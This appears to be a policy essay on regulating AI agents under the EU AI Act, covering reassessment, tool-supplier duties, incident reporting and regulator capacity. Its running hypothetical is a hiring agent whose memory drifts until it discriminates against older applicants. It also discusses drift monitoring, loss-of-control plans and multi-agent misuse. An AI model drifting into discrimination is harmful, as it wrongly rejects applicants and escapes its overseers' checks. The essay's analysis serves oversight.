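The Act regulates models and systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's risks depend on where it works, which tools it can reach and what permissions it has. They doubt that more detailed rules for models and systems would help much. They would also address the agent's surroundings, drawing on contract law, tort law and financial regulation, and improve regulators' ability to monitor agents in use. They describe the problem more fully than their solution, leaving most of its details to later work.

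In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the high-risk rules are already too demanding. One set of standards has to cover fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and too few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. Raposo also says that uncertain rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time. The essay does not discuss agents, but its point about standards applies to the hiring agent, because the company is unlikely to learn how to judge a shortlist from an accuracy rule written for every field. The shortage of notified bodies does not affect this agent, since its provider assesses it without one.

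### Disagreements about facts and about values

Gardhouse and colleagues contradict the Commission less than it seems. Both accept that the Act covers agents. The Commission's statement is about scope, while Gardhouse and colleagues object that the duties fit agents badly, which could be true even if every definition were perfect.

The main factual dispute is whether measurement can keep up with a changing agent. Nannini and colleagues believe that snapshots and thresholds can show when an agent has left its assessed range. Gardhouse and colleagues expect periodic reports to miss some of the most consequential effects. A year-long test could settle much of this. Providers would replay the same job applications through old and new versions of an agent's memory, then check how many of the problems found by applicants and recruiters also appeared in the replays.

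Raposo's claim that complicated rules protect people less reliably is also partly empirical. Researchers could test it by comparing how small and large companies comply once the high-risk rules take effect.

The disagreement about values is over who should bear the risk in the meantime. Suppose a provider cannot tell whether its agent has become harsher towards applicants over 50. Nannini and colleagues would keep the agent off the market, at the company's expense. If it stays on sale, the applicants bear the risk, mostly without knowing it. Raposo gives more weight to the danger that Europe "regulates itself out of its own AI industry". Better data would show how many people an agent wrongly rejects, but would not settle how many wrongful rejections are acceptable in return for faster recruitment or a stronger software industry.

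### What each legal instrument can change

| Instrument | What it could do for agents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards (Art. 40) | Set test methods for long runs and the contents of logs | Voluntary |
| Commission guidelines (Art. 96) | Describe acceptable modes of oversight and explain "foreseen" | Not binding |
| Delegated acts (Arts. 7, 11, 43) | Add high-risk uses, expand the technical documentation, alter assessment procedures | Cannot rewrite the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 |
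| New legislation | Bind tool suppliers, require continuous supervision, add high-risk fields | Slow and politically uncertain |

Test methods belong in standards once they have been tried out. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren proposes testing how an agent behaves when it interacts with other companies' agents, including under competition and conflicting instructions. Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Quebec AI institute Mila who also works at Microsoft, wants pilots before such tests go into a standard.

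Regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority supervises a company's tests, could supply the evidence. Every member state must have at least one, alone or jointly with other states, by 2 August 2027, and the AI Office may open another for the systems it supervises. Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith are protected from fines but can still be held liable for harm. If the standards bodies fail to produce standards, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead.

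The Commission could settle the meaning of a "foreseen" change fairly quickly through guidelines. Article 96(1)(c) already requires it to issue guidance on substantial modification, although Nannini and colleagues note that the article sets no deadline. That guidance could state whether drift within measured limits counts as foreseen. It could also state whether drift detected by security monitoring must trigger a review for substantial modification. Nothing currently specifies this, so providers have to reconcile the two procedures themselves.

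The guidance on monitoring after release, which the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027, is another opportunity. The Act originally provided for a binding template, but the 2026 amendment replaced it with a voluntary one to give providers more flexibility. For agents, the template could include a baseline, drift thresholds and a record of changes to memory and tools.

Gardhouse and Oueslati also want the AI Office to issue guidance for developers of systemic-risk models. These developers must consider foreseeable uses of their models in agents, but it is unclear how far this duty extends. It is also unclear what counts as an adequate plan against losing control of an agent, and who must deal with harm that arises only when agents interact.

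Delegated acts are binding rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted in the Act. Article 43(5) lets it update Annexes VI and VII, which contain the two assessment procedures, in light of technical progress. Article 43(6) lets it require a notified body to assess hiring systems. The power in Article 11(3) may be the most useful for regulating agents, because it lets the Commission amend the required contents of the technical documentation. The Commission could use it to require a list of permitted tools, the limits on memory and the results of tests near those limits.

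Nannini and colleagues want the Commission to use Article 43(5) before the first disputes arise, which seems sensible. But they mistakenly describe Article 97, which sets the procedure for delegated acts and lets the Parliament or the Council block one, as a review mechanism. They also suggest that delegated acts under it might amend the human oversight requirement in Article 14, which is not among the provisions that the Commission may amend this way. The 2026 amendment added three delegated powers, but they concern overlaps with product laws, the codes for notified bodies, and machinery.

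As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses and the banned practices every year. The Commission must also report by August 2028 on whether the Act needs new high-risk fields and whether the AI Office has enough powers, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. It can then propose amendments, which the Parliament and the Council would have to adopt.

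A similar limit applies to making very autonomous agents high-risk in every field. Nugteren describes a 2025 proposal by Yousefi and colleagues for a "Risk Jump", in which a high degree of autonomy would trigger the high-risk rules whatever the agent's purpose. Nugteren also suggests that the Commission consider autonomy thresholds under Article 7, but that article only allows new uses to be added within the eight fields already in Annex III. An autonomy rule for hiring agents would be possible but pointless, since they are already high-risk, and a rule for every office agent would need legislation.

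### Reassessment on a fixed schedule

An agent that changes through memory may never produce an obvious event that calls for a new assessment. Under a fixed schedule, the provider would repeat the assessment every six or twelve months, whether or not such an event had occurred.

Longer intervals between assessments allow a change in an agent's behaviour to affect more people before it is caught. For example, a supermarket chain might have 5,000 applicants aged over 50 each year, and its agent might begin to pass 4.2 percentage points fewer of them to a recruiter. If the change starts at a random time and the next assessment catches it, it lasts six months on average with annual assessments and affects about 105 people. Quarterly assessments reduce this to about 26.

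The Act already provides for periodic reassessment when a notified body certifies an Annex III system, because the certificate lasts at most four years and can be extended only after a reassessment. An assessment done through internal control does not expire. The Commission could therefore introduce periodic reassessment for hiring agents by extending the notified-body procedure to them. Requiring providers to repeat internal control every year would probably need legislation, because Article 43(4) requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified, and the Commission has no delegated power to change that paragraph.

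The cost of reassessment depends on how many agents a provider has to examine. Each customer's agent has its own memory, so a provider with 200 customers has 200 different agents. It could reassess a random sample and automate most of the replays, but people would still have to judge the doubtful results.

A provider that knows the test date can also prepare, for instance by clearing the agent's memory the week before. The drift alarms that Nannini and colleagues propose would react sooner and avoid needless tests of agents that haven't changed, but the provider sets the alarm thresholds. A schedule is therefore useful as a backstop if the assessor tests agents with their real memories and doesn't announce in advance which agents it will test.

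### Licensing actions instead of products

Two identical office agents can fall into different legal classes because their vendors marketed them differently. Licensing agents according to the actions they are allowed to take would avoid this. The law would list actions that need a licence, such as rejecting job applicants, signing contracts or paying out more than a certain sum. The software that runs an agent's tools would then block an unlicensed agent from taking those actions.

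None of the four positions includes exactly this scheme, but Nannini and colleagues give a reason for it when they observe that an agent's external effects determine which laws apply, whatever its internal design. Nugteren similarly distinguishes a narrow agent that queries a search engine from one with access to financial systems. Nugteren would also treat an agent that can start an action long after the original instruction differently from one that acts only when asked.

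Somebody would have to define the actions, license them and check that tools enforce the licences. Companies that now assess their own products would have to wait for an authority's decision, which would be hardest on small providers.

The scheme is also hard to apply when an action's effect depends on context. The same email tool can send a lunch invitation or a rejection, and software that checks only the tool call may not be able to distinguish them. Worse, the hiring agent can do serious harm without taking any licensed action, by ranking a good applicant fortieth and leaving the recruiter to send the rejection. Action licences would suit payments, deletions and other actions that software can easily recognise. For hiring, they could supplement the high-risk rules but not replace them.

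### Duties for tool suppliers

When an agent finds a tool during a run, the agent's provider has no contract with the tool's supplier. Article 72(2) requires the provider, where relevant, to analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, but Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act gives the provider no way to make the supplier cooperate. Recital 88 only encourages suppliers to help.

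New legislation could require suppliers to publish known error rates, announce changes in advance, keep records of calls for a few months and assist with investigations. If these duties had applied to the hiring agent's translation service, the software company could have checked the service's error rate for Polish before allowing the agent to use it. After the applicant complained, the company could have obtained a record of the faulty translation.

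But the duty would also fall on people who have never heard of AI agents used in hiring. The operator of a translation service does not know that a letter will affect someone's job application. A volunteer who runs a free currency converter might block all agents, or all European users, rather than keep records for strangers. The law would then make agents less useful without making the remaining tools much safer.

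A narrower duty would avoid most of this. It would apply only to suppliers that offer their tools for high-risk use, and high-risk agents could call only those tools. Suppliers would have a commercial reason to take part, because providers of high-risk agents would have to buy from them. A standard format for tool descriptions and the AI Office's voluntary contract terms could achieve some of the same results under current law, but neither would bind a supplier that chose not to use it.

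### Reporting incidents that involve several agents

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Either is hard to establish when the model, a tool and another company's agent all contributed. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI identified the agent responsible for a failed task in 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were uncertain about 15 to 30% of them. Current models would probably do better. But the study used full logs, and a company investigating a real incident may have only its own.

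The reports also go to different authorities. Model developers report to the AI Office, while most providers of high-risk systems report to a national authority. Under the amendment, providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises report to it instead. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, even if the person harmed lives in another country.

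Nugteren proposes that the AI Office coordinate joint investigations, with minimum rules on what companies must share. The Office would also accept reports from users, researchers and civil society groups, who can sometimes see patterns that don't appear in any single company's logs, such as several employers' agents rejecting the same group of applicants. They can already complain to a national authority, but only if they allege an infringement, and a harmful pattern can arise even when every company has followed the rules.

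Some of the evidence for such failures is weaker than it looks. Nugteren reports that two models, each safe by itself, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when they worked together and under 3% when they worked separately, and attributes the failure solely to their interaction. Judging by its title, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, the study is about deliberate misuse, so it shows little about accidents. The 2010 Flash Crash is a better example. Automated trading programs reacted to one another and temporarily wiped out almost $1 trillion in stock market value, although none of them had malfunctioned.

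Joint investigations would require companies to show an authority, and perhaps competitors, logs that may contain trade secrets and applicants' personal data. Companies may also fear that an honest report will be used against them in court. Aviation reduces this fear by separating safety investigations from decisions about blame. The AI Office could test a similar arrangement in a voluntary pilot programme, but only legislation could compel an unregulated tool supplier to take part.

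### Whether the authorities can do the work

All of these reforms would give more work to authorities that are short of specialists. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and people who promote AI as well as enforcement staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit alone and 200 for implementing the whole Act. For comparison, METR, a nonprofit that mainly tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour as agents, had 30 staff.

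Pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues put the base salary for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. At leading AI companies' European offices, it can reach $422,000 or more. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries and many receive allowances, but an engineer who can test agents would still usually earn far more elsewhere. The UK institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the Act does not specify where the AI Office should get its computing power.

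The 2026 amendment entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

National authorities may be the more urgent problem. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the Act cannot legally apply without national enforcement structures, although it can apply without standards because providers may show compliance in other ways. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that all 27 member states had designated authorities, but designated authorities are not necessarily ready. Gardhouse and colleagues found member states still working out how to structure and staff theirs. A German draft law from September 2025 planned 100 posts.

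The division of work can also slow enforcement. Suppose the developer of a language model sells its own hiring agent, and a national authority suspects that the agent discriminates. The AI Office supervises the developer, so the national authority has to send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. In the meantime, the national authority can take measures against the employer using the agent, but not against the developer, which could repair it.

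Sharing the work makes sense because the AI Office knows the models, while national authorities know local employers and languages. A technical team that any authority could call on would probably help more than 27 separate attempts to hire the same few experts. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest another inexpensive step: having the AI Office or another central body pool the information that authorities already collect under the Act.

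### Resident examiners

Banking offers a model of closer supervision. In the United States, federal examiners work on site at some of the largest banks. In the euro area, joint teams from the European Central Bank and national authorities follow each major bank throughout the year. These supervisors need not wait for an incident report, and they can order a bank to hold more capital or stop a risky practice. The law gives them their access, so the bank cannot negotiate it away.

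In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. *An update on independent evaluators*, its announcement, compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, so this arrangement is more open in that respect. But METR's access depends on an agreement with the company, and METR cannot order Anthropic to change a model or delay a release. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

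The arrangement also covers a model developer but not the many companies that build agents on its models. A team of six would be a fifth of the METR staff that Gardhouse and colleagues counted, and no authority could place such a team in every company that sells a hiring agent.

For those companies, continuous supervision would have to be largely automatic. The provider could give the authority standing access to selection rates, drift alarms and a list of new tools, and inspectors would visit when something looked wrong. Authorities can already demand documents and datasets, and under certain conditions source code, but the Act does not require providers to supply data continuously, so a general duty to do so would need legislation. It would also leave the authority with a large collection of sensitive information to protect.

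Giving supervisors access achieves little if they do not act on what they see. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them.

### Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is the first national framework specifically for agents, according to Nannini and colleagues. It advises companies to limit an agent's risks in advance, take risk into account in the design and keep people meaningfully accountable. It also warns that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. The framework is not binding, so ignoring it carries no penalty in itself, although Singapore's ordinary laws still apply.

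NIST, the US standards institute, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that the initiative identified three problems: decision chains are long and opaque, groups of agents behave unexpectedly, and long-running agents are practically impossible to watch in real time. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They could still help in Europe, where the committees writing the AI Act's standards lack tested methods for the same problems.

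The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the regulators for data protection, competition, communications and finance, has issued a call for views on agentic AI. The call creates no duties, and British companies that use agents remain bound by existing law, such as data protection and consumer law.

Some American states have passed binding laws, though not specifically for agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act base their main duties on who the developer is, not on what a system is for. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this avoids some of the EU's classification problems but limits the laws to large developers. Neither law is likely to cover a small company with a very capable hiring agent.

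The EU's binding rules contain little detail about agents. The Commission could add some by drawing on Singapore's framework in its guidelines, without waiting for a new law.

### What the postponement achieves

The 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for hiring and by a year for AI in regulated products. Nannini and colleagues predicted that a delay would help "in form but not in substance" because the draft standards did not cover agents that delegate to other agents, build up memory across sessions or discover new tools. They were discussing the Commission's original proposal, which would have started the rules once the Commission confirmed that enough support was available. The final law has fixed dates, so the rules will begin even if those gaps in the standards remain.

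In that case, the hiring agent's provider will have to show in December 2027 that it meets broadly worded requirements, even though there is no agreed test for them. A provider that keeps good records and gives its agent a fixed list of tools and restricted memory could probably do this. A provider whose agent finds its own tools would be in much the same position as today, except that it would be breaking the law if it could not show compliance.

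The amendment gives authorities time to recruit, and the sandboxes and the guidance on monitoring should both arrive before the hiring rules begin. Raposo's conclusion that it "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain" is therefore too pessimistic. But the sandboxes are due only four months before the rules begin and the guidance only three, which is late for a company that has to build monitoring into its product.

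At a chain with 50,000 applicants a year, almost 67,000 people will apply during the 16-month delay without the Act's rights to be told about a high-risk system and to receive an explanation. The delay also gives providers more time to put agents on the market under the exemption for existing designs.

In the remaining year, the Commission would do best to issue its guidance on substantial modification first. Article 96 already requires it, and providers need it before their first assessment, when they have to decide which changes to plan for and which limits to test. A test method for long runs should come next, as a common specification if the standard is late. Binding duties on tool suppliers could hardly apply by December 2027 because suppliers would need time to prepare, even though the amendment took only eight months from proposal to entry into force.
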